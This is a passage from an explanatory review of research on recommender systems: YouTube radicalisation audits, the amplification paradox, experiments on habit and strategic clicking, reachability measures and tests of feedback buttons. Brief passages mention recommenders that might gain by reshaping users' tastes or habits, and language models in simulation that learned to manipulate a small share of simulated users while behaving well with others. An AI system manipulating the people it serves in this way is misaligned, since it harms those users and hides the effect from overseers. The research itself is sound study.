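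A habit of staying up late would explain some of the findings at least as well as better recommendations would. Late-night use was still higher after the rise in total use had faded, whereas a recommender that had learned Ana's tastes better should also have held her attention for longer at lunchtime. Luo and colleagues argue that habit would repeat old viewing patterns rather than reshape the feed across 38 categories, but they overlook that the recommender would respond to a new habit. They acknowledge that they cannot fully rule out a broader change in users' willingness to engage.

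The experiment therefore shows that one small promotion can have lasting effects on late-night viewing, but the cause is uncertain. The researchers did not measure sleep or ask people how they felt, so the effect on users' welfare is also uncertain. Better-matched videos could make Ana's night more enjoyable but her next morning worse. Luo and colleagues suggest that platforms could deliberately use such campaigns to discover unmet demand, though they recognise that this conflicts with using them to protect users' well-being.

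### Giving both groups the same treatment afterwards

In *Focusing on the Long-term*, Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) studied whether people learn to ignore advertisements on Google search. In an ordinary experiment, the two groups see different advertisements, so a difference in clicks doesn't show whether the users themselves have changed. The researchers therefore added a post-period in which both groups saw the same kind of advertisements again. Any remaining difference in how often the groups clicked had to come from changes in the users.

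Suppose one group sees poor advertisements for two months while another sees the usual ones, and then both see the usual ones. If the first group now clicks on 1.9% of them and the second on 2.0%, the poor advertisements have made people about 5% less likely to click. Hohnhold and colleagues found that people's willingness to click depended on the quality of the advertisements they had seen before. Google used the results to justify halving the number of advertisements on its mobile search pages, which a short test of revenue would have discouraged.

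In the weeks after the sleep campaign, both groups had the same ranking rule again, as in a post-period, but the same rule produces different feeds when its records differ. Suppose a platform shows Ana's group extra political videos for a month and nobody's tastes change. Her group will still have clicked on more politics, because more was on offer. When the month ends, the recommender treats those clicks as a sign of interest and keeps politics near the top. The group goes on watching more politics, and a researcher could mistake this for a lasting change in taste. Personalisation can also hide a real change. If Ana has grown tired of politics, the system may replace political videos with others so effectively that her watch time stays the same.

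For the comparison to work, the platform also has to reset what the recommender has learned. It could save a copy of each user's profile before the trial and restore it afterwards. Random assignment would make the restored profiles similar on average in the two groups. The platform would also have to undo any follows made during the trial. On X, such accounts kept supplying posts to users after they had left the algorithmic feed. Profile updates would have to stop during the comparison, because they could quickly turn small differences between users into large differences between their feeds.

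Resetting only half of each group would separate the recommender's learning from the users' change. These invented figures give average minutes of late-night viewing per person after a campaign like the one with the celebrities:

| | Profile kept | Profile reset |
|---|---|---|
| Campaign group | 21.4 | 20.4 |
| Control group | 20.0 | 19.6 |

The campaign group watches 1.4 minutes more than the control group when both keep their profiles, and 0.8 minutes more when both groups' profiles are reset. The 0.8 minutes must come from the users, while the other 0.6 minutes depend on what the recommender learned during the campaign. Resetting lowers viewing even in the control group, because the restored profiles are out of date.

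Some contamination would remain because parts of a recommender learn from everyone's data, so the campaign group's responses can alter the control group's feeds. Luo and colleagues expect this to make their estimates too small. To remove this contamination, the platform would need to restore the shared model as well as personal profiles, or train a separate model for each group.

The 0.8 minutes could reflect a new taste, a later bedtime or the discovery of a singer whom people now search for by name. Offering everyone the same list of unfamiliar videos at the same hour would help to distinguish these explanations.

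The same design would work for a long-horizon recommender. A company could give one group RecoMind and another a myopic ranker for several months, then switch both groups to the myopic ranker with restored profiles. Any remaining difference between the groups would show that the two rankers had affected users differently, but not that changing users had improved RecoMind's results. Engineers could check whether it had by using the test from *Discovering Agents* and retraining the policy in a simulator where responses no longer depend on earlier videos.

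## Audits and viewing records: how far recommendations lead people

*The YouTube Nazi Panic was just another moral panic*, a post on the blog Noahpinion, breaks the popular story of radicalisation on YouTube into three steps. First, someone watches one or two right-wing videos by accident or out of curiosity. The recommender then offers her more of them, including more extreme ones. Finally, watching them changes her beliefs.

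Outsiders can check the second step by recording what YouTube recommends, but they can't check the third step that way. In the randomised trial that measured attitudes, one session of slanted recommendations barely changed them. Researchers have used three main designs to study where recommendations lead.

| Design | What it shows | What it leaves mixed together |
|---|---|---|
| Automated accounts that follow recommendations | What the platform offers a scripted viewer | Nothing about choice, because the viewer makes none |
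| Records of what real people watched | Where people end up | Their tastes and the recommender's influence |
| Real accounts or copied histories that follow a fixed rule | What the platform offers someone with a realistic past | Tastes and earlier recommendations, which both shaped that past |

Most of the better studies describe YouTube after 2019, when it changed its recommender to show fewer "borderline" videos, which come close to breaking its rules. YouTube claimed that the change halved the watch time these videos got from recommendations.

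### Automated accounts

In *Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations*, Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues (2023) used 100,000 automated browsers, known as sock puppets. Each sock puppet watched 100 videos, for 30 seconds apiece, from one political category on a range from very left to very right. It then recorded its YouTube homepage and followed the "up next" suggestions for 20 steps.

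The homepages matched the training closely. The first recommendation was a very-right video for 65.5% of the very-right puppets and a very-left one for 58% of the very-left puppets. For very-right puppets, the share of very-right videos was 37% higher at the end of the trail than at the start, with no comparable rise on the left. The average score of those very-right videos rose only from 0.77 to 0.79 on a scale from −1 to +1. This average is less informative than the share because all videos classed as very right score at least 0.6, so it could not change much.

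Haroon and colleagues also counted recommendations to channels on existing lists of "problematic" sources. These rose from 1.2% of recommendations at the first step to 2.5% at the tenth, and 36% of the puppets were shown at least one. The lists include QAnon and white-identity channels, but also categories such as "Socialist" and "Religious Conservative", so the figures overstate how often the puppets were shown extremist channels.

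Few people use YouTube the way these puppets did. The puppets watched only political videos and then followed every recommendation, whereas news makes up 3% to 11% of the videos people watch on the site. Haroon and colleagues acknowledge that they have no data on what real users would click.

Even the direction of any political lean is uncertain. Haroon and colleagues found a bias to the right, but PsyPost's *YouTube's recommendation system exhibits left-leaning bias, new study suggests* describes another bot audit that found a bias to the left and a tendency to return viewers to the centre. The result probably depends heavily on the starting videos and on how researchers classify videos as centrist.

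### What real viewers watched

Viewing records include people's own choices, which audits using bots leave out. Penn CSSLab's *Examining the consumption of radical content on YouTube* summarises an earlier study by Homa Hosseinmardi and colleagues, which found that people did not on average watch more radical content over time or later in long sessions. Those who watched it also tended to seek out similar material on other sites. But these records show what people clicked on and don't include the other videos YouTube offered them.

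In *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users to alternative and extremist YouTube channels* (2023), Chen, Nyhan and colleagues used a browser extension to record which videos 1,181 Americans watched and which recommendations appeared on each video's page. The recording lasted a median of 133 days per participant in the second half of 2020. The researchers distinguished extremist channels, such as those of white nationalists, from "alternative" ones, which roughly match the anti-woke channels in earlier research.

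Only 6.1% of participants watched any extremist video, and 0.6% of participants accounted for 80% of the time spent on them. The heaviest viewers tended to have scored high on hostile sexism in a 2018 survey. The researchers' model predicts 0.4 minutes a week on alternative channels for someone with the lowest score and 383 minutes for someone with the highest, though the upper figure is very uncertain. Most views came from people who already subscribed to a channel of the same type.

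About half the visits to alternative and extremist videos came from outside YouTube, for example through links on social media, but so did about 41% of visits to ordinary videos. The first figure is therefore weaker evidence than it seems of demand independent of YouTube's recommendations.

To look for rabbit holes, Chen and colleagues applied four conditions in turn, so each row of the table includes the conditions above it.

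| Condition | Share of video visits | Share of participants |
|---|---|---|
| Followed a recommendation to an alternative or extremist channel | 0.17% | 7.3% |
| The channel was of a more extreme type than the one before | 0.07% | 5.4% |
| She did not subscribe to that channel | 0.02% | 4.7% |
| She did not subscribe to any channel of that type | 0.01% | 3.0% |

The share of visits, one in 10,000, is a poor measure of the danger. If a recommendation leads someone to an extremist channel and she subscribes, her later visits no longer meet the last condition, even if she watches for hundreds of hours. The share of participants is a better guide, and 3% of American adults would be more than seven million people. Many of them may have watched one video and left, so this isn't an estimate of how many became radicals. Chen and colleagues call their figures a lower bound.

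### Real people who click by rule

For *Evaluating Echo Chambers, Rabbit Holes, and Radicalization Pathways on YouTube*, Brown, Bisbee and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,639 American users in autumn 2020. Participants stayed logged in to their own accounts while a browser plug-in recorded what YouTube recommended. Each started from one of 24 videos, assigned at random. Some then clicked on whatever interested them most, while others followed a fixed rule, such as always clicking the second recommendation.

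When participants chose videos freely, Republicans received somewhat more conservative recommendations than the others, but this difference disappeared when participants followed fixed rules. Brown and colleagues conclude that YouTube users are in mild echo chambers, caused mainly by their own behaviour.

This conclusion slightly understates the recommender's responsibility. The study also found that the video on the screen strongly predicted the ideology of the next recommendations, whoever was watching. Suppose that 70% of recommendations share the political side of the current video. A Republican who always picks conservative videos will then see 70% conservative recommendations, and a Democrat who always picks liberal videos will see 30%. If the recommender ignored the current video, both would see the same mix whatever they clicked. The gap therefore requires both the users' choices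 and a recommender that responds to them.

Over successive clicks, the recommendations covered a narrower ideological range and drifted towards moderately conservative content, for Democrats as well as Republicans. On average, the recommendations did not become extreme. The study followed a convenience sample for a single session, so it cannot show what happens over months.

The project's main findings have changed since its first reports, partly because it now defines its terms differently. Brookings' *Echo chambers, rabbit holes, and ideological bias* described an earlier analysis of 527 participants, who each followed fixed rules for 20 steps. It defined a rabbit hole as a set of recommendations that had become both narrow and extreme, and found that 14 participants, about 3%, had ended up in one. The 2026 paper calls that process a radicalisation pathway and uses "rabbit hole" for a run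 of similar videos, extreme or not. Its strong evidence of rabbit holes therefore doesn't contradict the earlier account.

Brown, Bisbee and colleagues (2022) originally said in *Echo Chambers, Rabbit Holes, and Algorithmic Bias* that the algorithm itself pushed people into mild echo chambers, because liberals and conservatives received slightly different recommendations even under fixed rules. The published paper no longer attributes this to the algorithm.

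The conservative drift has several possible explanations. According to the Brookings account, the study cannot show whether YouTube's catalogue leans conservative or the algorithm selects conservative videos from a balanced catalogue. The NESS's *Echochambers and Rabbit Holes* (2026), a commentary on the published paper, mentions that conservative videos may attract more views, watch time or likes. In that case the drift would be a side effect of optimising engagement, and nobody at YouTube would have had to intend it.

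### Bots with copied histories

*Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2023) compares what people actually watched next with what bots given the same viewing history watched by following recommendations. Suppose Ana watched 120 videos. Four bots watch the first 60, which gives YouTube the same information about each. One bot then watches Ana's remaining 60. The other three choose their next 60 from the recommendations: one always picks the top video in the sidebar, one picks at random from the sidebar and one picks at random from the homepage.

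The researchers did this with 125 real histories from a panel of 87,988 Americans. They deliberately included many heavy viewers of far-right videos, who supplied only about 1% of the histories in the larger sample.

On average, the bots that followed recommendations watched videos that were less partisan than those watched by the bot that copied the real person. The gap was small for centrists and large for heavy far-right viewers. Each far-right video among the first 60 widened the gap by 0.002 to 0.003 on a scale whose standard deviation is 0.08, so 30 such videos would widen it by roughly one standard deviation. Bursts of far-right viewing didn't make the recommender overreact. People who had just watched several far-right videos went on to watch more partisan content than the bots that followed recommendations from the same point.

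Hosseinmardi and colleagues call the difference between what the person watches and what the bot watches the user's preference. This understates the recommender's influence, because the person also had recommendations on her screen. If a sidebar lists 30 videos and three are far-right, a bot that picks at random chooses a far-right video 10% of the time, while a viewer who always looks for one chooses one every time. The method counts the whole difference as her preference, although she might have found fewer of these videos without the sidebar. Chen and colleagues found that 41% of the recommendations beside an extremist video led to another extremist video, so such a viewer gets considerable help.

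The experiment is therefore strong evidence that YouTube in 2023 was not pushing passive viewers towards the far right. It provides much less evidence about how far the recommender helps people who already want to go there.

A second experiment tested how quickly the recommender responds when tastes change. Bots watched 30 or 120 videos from a far-right viewer's history, then switched to a centrist's. Within about 30 videos, far-right content had almost vanished from the sidebar in both cases. The homepage adjusted more slowly, especially after the longer history, and still showed a few far-right videos 90 videos later. The bots compressed months of viewing into two or three days, which may have affected these times.

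### The amplification paradox

Several audits have found that blindly following recommendations leads to more extreme content, while viewing records suggest that recommenders are not the main reason people watch it. *The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems* (Horta Ribeiro, Veselovsky and West, 2023) uses a simulation to show how both findings could be true of the same recommender.

The model has 600 users and 600 videos on five topics, from far left to far right. The centre has 200 videos that appeal to many users, and each extreme has 75 that appeal to few. To score a video for Ana, the recommender finds the ten users whose histories are most similar to hers and calculates what share of them have watched it, giving more weight to more similar users. It then offers her 20 videos she hasn't seen.

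When simulated users picked at random from these offers, the extreme topics became more common wherever the users had started. For those who began with one far-right video, the far-right share of recommendations rose from about 13% to 17% in 20 steps. In another simulation, by Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, users were more likely to pick videos they valued. On average, these users watched less extreme content with the recommender than when they chose in the same way from the whole catalogue.

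How people choose among recommended videos can matter more than which videos are recommended. Suppose 3 of the 20 videos are far-right. Someone picking at random chooses one of them 15% of the time. If Ana values each far-right video at 0.1 and each of the others at 1, and picks in proportion to value, she chooses a far-right one less than 2% of the time. Someone with the opposite tastes does so 64% of the time. An audit that clicks at random would overestimate how often Ana chooses far-right videos and underestimate how often the other viewer does.

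The result depends on how few people want a topic rather than how extreme it is, so Horta Ribeiro and colleagues expect the same pattern for videos about Japanese carpentry. Later work fits this account. *The Anatomy of Rabbit Holes* (Keijzer, Erhard and colleagues, 2026) mapped 154,311 recommendation links between YouTube videos and found that conspiracy videos formed small, sparse networks. A video's view count predicted how often YouTube recommended it, but its emotional tone did not. In an offline test, *Datasets for Navigating Sensitive Topics in Recommendation Systems* (2025) found that personalised algorithms amplified content with warnings, such as those for gore, less than random selection or a list of the most popular items did.

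The authors present their model as an existence proof and tried only one set of parameters. The paradox itself may be smaller than it seemed in 2023, because the bots with copied histories ended up with more moderate videos even though they also followed recommendations blindly. The model also fixes users' tastes in advance, so it can explain why people don't watch what the recommender offers but can't show whether watching would change what they want.

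### Supply and demand

The political scientist Kevin Munger argues in *Susan Wojcicki Wants You To Think That YouTube's Algorithm is All-Powerful* that critics have focused too much on recommendations. He thinks YouTube mattered because it made political videos cheap to produce and easy to watch or listen to at work. He says the algorithm matches this supply to existing demand and speeds up some trends, but most of the trends would exist without it.

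Munger's main example is Caleb, the subject of the New York Times podcast series *Rabbit Hole*. Caleb was a lonely young man who watched a recommended video by a far-right YouTuber, then many more, and became a radical. Munger asks how different the algorithm would have had to be to prevent this. The YouTuber was popular, so many other ways of recommending videos would also have led Caleb to him. If YouTube had then played the YouTuber's videos one after another, as a cable news channel runs its programmes, Munger bets that much the same thing would have happened. He adds that between about 2013 and 2017, English-language YouTube had plenty of far-right videos in the style Caleb liked and very few left-wing ones. Caleb later left the far right after watching left-wing creators who had adopted that style.

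The argument about supply is persuasive, because a recommender cannot show a left-wing alternative that nobody has made. But the recommender also affects supply, since creators learn what it promotes and make more of it, as publishers reportedly did after Facebook changed its weights in 2018. The argument about Caleb is only a thought experiment, and in the real case a recommendation did start the process.

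Measures of demand have a similar problem, because earlier recommendations may have shaped what people want. Munger concedes that creators help to shape demand and that Caleb did not start out wanting far-right politics. Chen and colleagues raise the same problem with their own data. Their survey measured resentment in late 2018, when YouTube might already have made some participants more resentful by recommending hostile videos. Suppose Ben discovered an extremist channel through a recommendation in 2017 and subscribed. In the 2020 data he appears as a resentful subscriber who seeks out such videos, and his later visits count as demand. If a bot copied his history in 2023, it would reproduce the same taste, and researchers would attribute that taste to him.

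The older evidence doesn't resolve this. *Auditing Radicalization Pathways on YouTube* (Horta Ribeiro, Ottoni and colleagues, 2020) examined 330,925 videos on 349 channels. Haroon and colleagues cite it as showing that many users had moved from moderate to extreme channels, but point out that such data cannot separate the recommender's role from the users' own choices. On the other side, Hosseinmardi and colleagues cite research showing that when the right-wing network Parler shut down, its users found similar conspiracy material elsewhere. This shows that the demand no longer depended on any one platform, but not where it came from. It is plausible that recommendations shaped demand earlier, but this is almost impossible to test on YouTube because nobody can now rerun the platform as it was before 2019.

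### TikTok, Instagram and X

Munger thinks the algorithm is central to TikTok in a way it never was to YouTube. On a short-video feed, the next clip plays unless the user swipes it away, so always accepting the recommendation is closer to normal use than it is on a page with 30 suggestions. Findings from YouTube's sidebar may therefore not apply to TikTok.

We Demain's *Quand les algorithmes façonnent le débat politique* (2026) reports an audit of TikTok, Instagram and X for the Finnish innovation fund Sitra. Researchers used 24 fictitious accounts to pose as people aged 18 to 24 in France, Finland and Romania. Of the political posts these accounts saw, 58% were right-wing, 26% left-wing and 16% centrist. Even accounts that showed interest only in left-wing content saw more from the right. The feeds also changed abruptly, showing almost no politics for several sessions and then a great deal.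 The researchers found nothing in the accounts' behaviour to explain these changes.

This is weak evidence about what the algorithms favour. Twenty-four accounts are few for three countries and three platforms, and the imbalance may reflect what people were posting. The pattern also varied, with centrist, pro-government posts dominating in Romania and X showing more left-wing content in France than the other two platforms did. The most interesting result is that accounts that signalled an interest in left-wing content still received more from the right. Simply matching posts to users' interests would not produce this unless left-wing posts were scarce.

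### Does weak drift rule out an incentive?

The weak average drift is good evidence against the popular story about YouTube since 2019. It also counts against Russell's suggestion that recommenders push people towards extremes because extreme users are easier to predict. If YouTube's system had learned to push most viewers towards extremes, bots that followed every recommendation should have ended up at much more extreme videos.

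This evidence is much weaker against the general claim that a recommender can gain by changing its users, because the profitable change need not be political. A system could gain by making Ana keener on long gaming videos or getting her used to watching after midnight, and an audit that scores videos on a left-right political scale would miss both.

Auditors could even mistake manipulation for moderation. In Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, the recommender polarised left-wing users by showing them right-wing articles, and right-wing users by showing them left-wing articles. By the measure that Hosseinmardi and colleagues use, showing left-wing articles to a right-wing user would count as a moderating effect. Nothing in their data suggests that YouTube polarises users in this way, but the average slant of recommendations cannot rule it out.

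Averages can also hide effects on small groups. The language models that learned to manipulate 2% of simulated users behaved well with everybody else. The 3% of participants who encountered rabbit holes in each of the two American studies may have had bad luck or unusual tastes, or the system may have targeted them. Neither study was designed to distinguish between these explanations.

YouTube's own intervention also makes weak drift harder to interpret. If staff demote borderline videos, recommendations can stay moderate even though engagement alone would favour extreme ones. Weak drift would then show that the demotion worked, and the incentive to recommend extreme videos could still be present.

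Narrowing is more relevant to Russell's argument than extremity, because he thinks the algorithm gains from predictability. Brown and colleagues found that recommendations became narrower as people followed them. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) found something similar in simulations, where the range of items each user consumed shrank over time with every recommender tested, however heavily users relied on it. But a recommender that offers more of whatever someone last watched will also narrow their feed, even if it gains nothing from a change in their tastes.

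## Surveys, lab studies and control tests: how much users steer

If Ana's feed narrows, she may never have tried to widen it, or she may have had no way to. Most audits can't distinguish between these cases, because they record what a platform showed and not what it would have shown a user who behaved differently. Other researchers study user agency more directly. They ask people how much control they feel, observe how people behave when they think an algorithm is learning from them, calculate which items users could reach, and test the buttons platforms provide.

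### Felt control on YouTube

Lukoff and colleagues surveyed 120 American YouTube users, asking each to name three things about the mobile app that made them feel most in control of their time and three that made them feel least in control. These were fairly heavy users, with a median of 101 minutes a day on YouTube. They gave 467 answers that named a specific feature, and the table shows the main ones.

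| Feature | Answers | Share describing less control |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations | 128 | 77% |
| Ads | 55 | 98% |
| Playlists | 39 | 0% |
| Search | 36 | 33% |
| Subscriptions | 35 | 0% |
| Autoplay | 32 | 87% |
| Watch history and statistics | 28 | 7% |
| Notifications | 15 | 53% |

People tended to feel in control when they had decided something in advance, such as which videos to put in a playlist. They felt less in control when the app acted first or made a suggestion that was hard to refuse.

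More accurate recommendations would remove only some of the complaints. All 42 answers about irrelevant recommendations described a loss of control, but so did 53% of the 45 answers about relevant ones, often because the person couldn't resist one more video. One participant used the "Not interested" button to hide videos that they found interesting and tempting but not educational.

The survey doesn't show whether people feel in control overall, because everyone had to name both things that made them feel more in control and things that made them feel less. People may also take credit when they feel in control and blame the app when they don't. Lukoff and colleagues set aside 28 answers that attributed being in control to willpower, and only one that attributed a lack of control to willpower.

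People also don't always want control. In design sessions with 13 YouTube users, participants preferred more control when they had a specific aim, such as cooking a recipe, but were happy to let the app choose when they just wanted to relax.

### Habit and self-control

Experiments can show more than surveys about whether people use these apps more than they would like. In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) combined a randomised experiment with an economic model of habit and self-control. Brookings' *Digital addiction*, a summary of their later policy brief, reports that about 2,000 American adults took part in 2020.

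The researchers paid some participants to use social media less for a limited period. These participants still used it less after the payments stopped, which suggests that use is habit-forming. The researchers also let people limit their own future screen time, which reduced use substantially. Someone who expects to stop when she wants to has no reason to limit herself in advance, so the demand for limits suggests a self-control problem.

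Using their model, Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use. If Ana were typical and spent 90 minutes a day on these apps, about 28 of those minutes would be due to such problems. The estimate depends on the model as well as the data, because nobody can observe how long the same people would have used the apps if they had perfect self-control.

Participants also seemed to overlook how today's use increases tomorrow's, and to be partly unaware of their self-control problems. This counts against Kleinberg and colleagues' assumption that users correctly predict what a visit will be worth to them.

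The experiment covers the use of whole apps, so it doesn't show how much of the 31% recommendations cause. Messages from friends, notifications and boredom could all contribute. But a recommender with a long horizon can raise engagement by strengthening users' habits, without changing which subjects they like, because a longer session tonight makes another one tomorrow more likely.

### Clicks as instructions

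Users can also try to influence the recommender. Suppose a cat video is worth 1 to Ana, but she believes that clicking on it will fill her next ten recommendations with cat videos worth 0.5 each. If she ignores it, she expects ten varied videos worth 0.8 each. Clicking is worth 1 + (10 × 0.5) = 6 and ignoring it is worth 10 × 0.8 = 8, so she ignores a video she would have enjoyed. A platform that treats clicks as preferences will infer that she doesn't like cat videos.

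In *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) tested whether people behave like this. They built a music player and analysed data from 657 participants, who each had two five-minute listening sessions. The player chose songs at random throughout, so differences in behaviour could not come from differences in the recommendations.

The researchers told a randomly chosen half of the participants that the system would learn their tastes and then recommend music to them. They told the rest that it was learning what people in general like. Before the second session, they also told some participants that the algorithm would give more weight to likes and dislikes, and others that it would give more weight to how long they listened. They gave a third group no such information.

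People told about likes and dislikes used those buttons on an average of 11.7 songs, compared with 6.4 for people told about listening time. People who expected personal recommendations gave 3.6 more likes and dislikes than those who didn't, skipped more songs within five seconds, and spent less time on each song. They seem to have given up some listening to teach the system faster.

Participants might have done what they thought the researchers wanted. This could explain why people told about likes used the like button more, but it explains the effect of expecting recommendations less convincingly, because those instructions named no particular behaviour. Expecting a personal result could also have made people pay more attention, without any plan to influence the algorithm.

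Participants' comments after the experiment are clearer evidence of planning. One participant hated a Blink-182 song but gave it a thumbs-up to hear similar bands. Others described browsing privately or keeping several accounts so that a friend's link wouldn't affect their recommendations. About 47% of participants reported clear strategic behaviour on real platforms. This figure is rough, since Cen and colleagues had ChatGPT classify the comments in ten separate sessions and the share had a standard deviation of 19 percentage points.

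If people behave this way on real platforms, most recommenders treat clicks as a more reliable guide to preferences than they are. A new ranker might get more likes in an A/B test because users enjoy its choices, or because they are working harder to correct them. Strategic clicks would also make training on old logs less reliable, since the usual reweighting assumes that a user in a given situation would respond to a video the same way whichever policy chose it. Carroll and colleagues' method for estimating preference shifts needs a known link between preferences and choices, and that link would change whenever users changed their beliefs about the algorithm.

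The experiment doesn't show whether strategic users get better recommendations. Shirali's model suggests steering can require considerable foresight, and Ana may be wrong about what her clicks do.

### Items that no rating can bring to the top

Even a user who knew exactly how the system worked might be unable to get it to recommend some items. In *Recommendations and User Agency*, Dean, Rich and Recht (2019) call an item reachable for a user if she could get the system to recommend it by changing her ratings, for example by editing old ones or rating a new batch of recommendations. This definition doesn't require predicting what she will actually do.

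Suppose a recommender describes each video by two numbers, one for cookery and one for politics. The catalogue has a cookery lesson at (1, 0), a political debate at (0, 1) and a short film about food policy at (0.4, 0.4). Let Ana's tastes be (a, b), where neither number is negative and they are not both zero. The dot products give these scores:

lesson = a, debate = b, film = 0.4(a + b)

The larger of a and b is at least half their sum, so it always exceeds 0.4(a + b). The film therefore never comes first, even for somebody who likes both subjects equally. With tastes of (1, 1), the scores are 1, 1 and 0.8. If the film were at (0.6, 0.6), it would score 1.2 for the same person and come first.

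The restriction to non-negative tastes matters because a user at (−1, −1), who dislikes both subjects, would get the film first as the least bad option. It scores −0.8 for her, and the others score −1. But if the catalogue also had a video at (−1, −1), it would score 2 for her, and the film would come first for nobody. In general, if the items are points on a sheet of paper with a rubber band stretched around them, only the items at the band's corners can be a user's single top choice.

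Slate length and filters also affect which items a user can reach. If Ana's tastes are (1, 0), the film ranks second, so a slate of two includes it. If the system removes videos she has already seen, the film moves to the top once she has watched the lesson. An item is most likely to stay out of reach when slates are short and many other items compete with it.

Dean and colleagues audited models trained on about 10 million ratings of 10,681 films. When the model described each film with 16 numbers, they found that about 60% of films were available to users who had seen fewer than 100. With 256 or 512 numbers, about 99% were available. These figures are minimums, because the test can miss some available films. The films it classed as unavailable tended to be less popular, and the problem could reinforce itself, since people rarely rate films the system never recommends.

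Larger models can make more films available, but users need more control to reach them. The models describe each film with a list of numbers, and a user can reach every available film if she can freely change as many sufficiently different ratings as there are numbers in the list. When the researchers let users rate only five new films, users could reach more of the catalogue with the smaller models.

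### Chance and control

Some recommenders choose partly at random, so an item can appear without being the top choice. Curmei, Dean and Recht (2021), in *Quantifying Availability and Discovery in Recommender Systems via Stochastic Reachability*, therefore define reachability as the highest probability of a recommendation that a user can achieve. They study a rule that picks item i with probability

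exp(βsᵢ) / (exp(βs₁) + exp(βs₂) + …)

where sᵢ is the item's score and a higher β makes the choice less random. If Ana's tastes are (0.5, 0.5), the three videos score 0.5, 0.5 and 0.4. With β = 2, she gets the food film 29% of the time, and with β = 50 only about 0.3% of the time.

Randomness can give Ana access to the film without giving her control over when it appears. Curmei and colleagues measure her influence by "lift", the highest probability she can achieve divided by the probability without strategic behaviour. If Ana can raise an item's chances from 1% to 20%, its lift is 20. In their tests on film ratings, more randomness let users reach more items with better-than-chance probability but reduced lift. Very high lifts can be misleading because they may come from a tiny starting probability.

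They also prove that a recommender can make every item reachable without becoming less accurate. In Ana's case, a designer can add a third number to each video's list so that all the lists, treated as vectors, have the same magnitude. The lesson becomes (1, 0, 0), the debate (0, 1, 0) and the original food film (0.4, 0.4, 0.82). If every user starts with 0 for the new number, all the predictions stay the same. But Ana's ratings can now change her third number, and if her tastes became (0.4, 0.4, 0.82), the film would score about 1 and the other two videos 0.4 each. The proof assumes that users can give ratings of any size and have enough suitable items to rate, so a user with a five-star scale and a short history may still be unable to reach the film.

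The type of model can also limit users. Curmei and colleagues tested one that scores each film using the user's ratings of similar films. Films with higher average ratings remained more available even when users did everything possible to reach other films, so users' behaviour could not fully explain this bias. In this best case, the bias was much weaker for a model that used dot products.

### Control over several steps

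These measures cover one round of recommendations, but what Ana can rate tomorrow depends on how she responds today. *A Unified Causal Framework for Auditing Recommender Systems for Ethical Concerns* (Sharma, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) extends reachability to several rounds and adds a measure of other people's influence.

| Measure | What the auditor changes | What the auditor calculates |
|---|---|---|
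| Future reachability | Ana's responses to her next k recommendations | The highest probability of getting an item afterwards |
| Past reachability | Ana's ratings of the last k items she saw | The highest probability of getting an item now |
| Instability | Another user's past or future ratings | The largest resulting change in Ana's recommendations |

To measure future reachability, the auditor has to let the recommender respond at each step, because a different rating may change which video it recommends later. To measure past reachability, the auditor keeps the items Ana saw, changes only her ratings and retrains the system.

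Suppose Ana's feed is now almost all cat videos. Sharma and colleagues don't count this as a violation of her agency if different past ratings would have given her a more varied feed. That is too lenient if she couldn't have known how her ratings would affect her feed. Future reachability is a better guide to her present position, because it shows whether she could get dog videos if she started to prefer them.

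In experiments on film ratings, users could reach more with five steps than with one, but other users could also disrupt their recommendations more. A simple dot-product model gave users more reach than a recurrent neural network, which processes a history in order, but the neural network was more stable. Sharma and colleagues conclude that randomness increases reachability, which contradicts their own experiments. Like Curmei and colleagues, they found much greater lift when there was less randomness.

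All these calculations assume that the user finds the best possible response. Low reachability is therefore good evidence that a user lacks power over her recommendations, but high reachability is weak evidence that an ordinary person could use that power. The measures also leave out users' control over how long they stay, which is half of user agency. The figures come from models trained on public datasets, so they don't describe any platform's live feed.

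### Testing YouTube's buttons

Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, tested YouTube's controls on the live platform. For *Does This Button Work?* (2022), 22,722 volunteers shared data about their use of YouTube. Mozilla gave participants a button for rejecting videos, which sent YouTube a different kind of feedback in each of four groups. A control group provided the baseline rate of bad recommendations.

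Deccan Herald's *YouTube's dislike button rarely shifts recommendations, researchers say* gives the results. The last column applies them to somebody who would otherwise have received 100 unwanted recommendations.

| Feedback | Reduction in unwanted recommendations | Remaining out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Don't recommend channel | 43% | 57 |
| Remove from watch history | 29% | 71 |
| Dislike | 12% | 88 |
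| Not interested | 11% | 89 |

The control group makes this much stronger evidence than users' complaints, because recommendations can change for many reasons after somebody presses a button. But the test counted videos similar to the rejected one, and a person who rejects one cat video may still want others. The volunteers had also chosen to help investigate YouTube, so they may have been unusually dissatisfied with it.

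Blocking a channel probably worked best because it is a firm instruction about a specific source, though other channels can still supply similar videos. A ranking model can more easily outweigh a dislike with evidence that Ana watches such videos to the end. Facebook's model of clicks on the X in the corner of a post raised "worth your time" ratings, so negative feedback isn't inherently weak.

The results also show why researchers shouldn't treat users' sense of control as actual control. Three participants in the survey by Lukoff and colleagues said that "Not interested" made them feel more in control, yet it was the least effective of the four kinds of feedback. But most people in Mozilla's own research felt that the controls did nothing and experimented with various buttons, according to Mozilla's summary of the study. Engadget reports that some avoided unwanted recommendations by watching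 videos while logged out or through a VPN, which hides where a user is connecting from.

### Written requests

Some platforms now let users describe in words what they want to see. In February 2026, Meta launched a feature called Dear Algo on Threads, its text-based social network. A user writes a public post asking for more or less of a subject, and the system adjusts her feed for three days.

Written requests could solve two of the problems above. Ana could ask for films about food policy even if no pattern of ratings would bring one to the top, though this would work only if the ranker gave her request enough weight and such a film existed. She also wouldn't have to pretend to like or dislike anything to get her recommendations changed, so her clicks would be better evidence of what she enjoys. However, participants in the workshop on non-engagement signals warned that few people may bother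 to write requests.

A platform could test such a feature much as Mozilla tested the buttons, by letting everyone write requests but at first acting on the requests of only a random half of users. The difference between the two groups' feeds would show how far the system follows instructions. The platform should also check what happens after the adjustment ends, since a request that Ana has to repeat every three days gives her less control than one that lasts.

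### What European law requires

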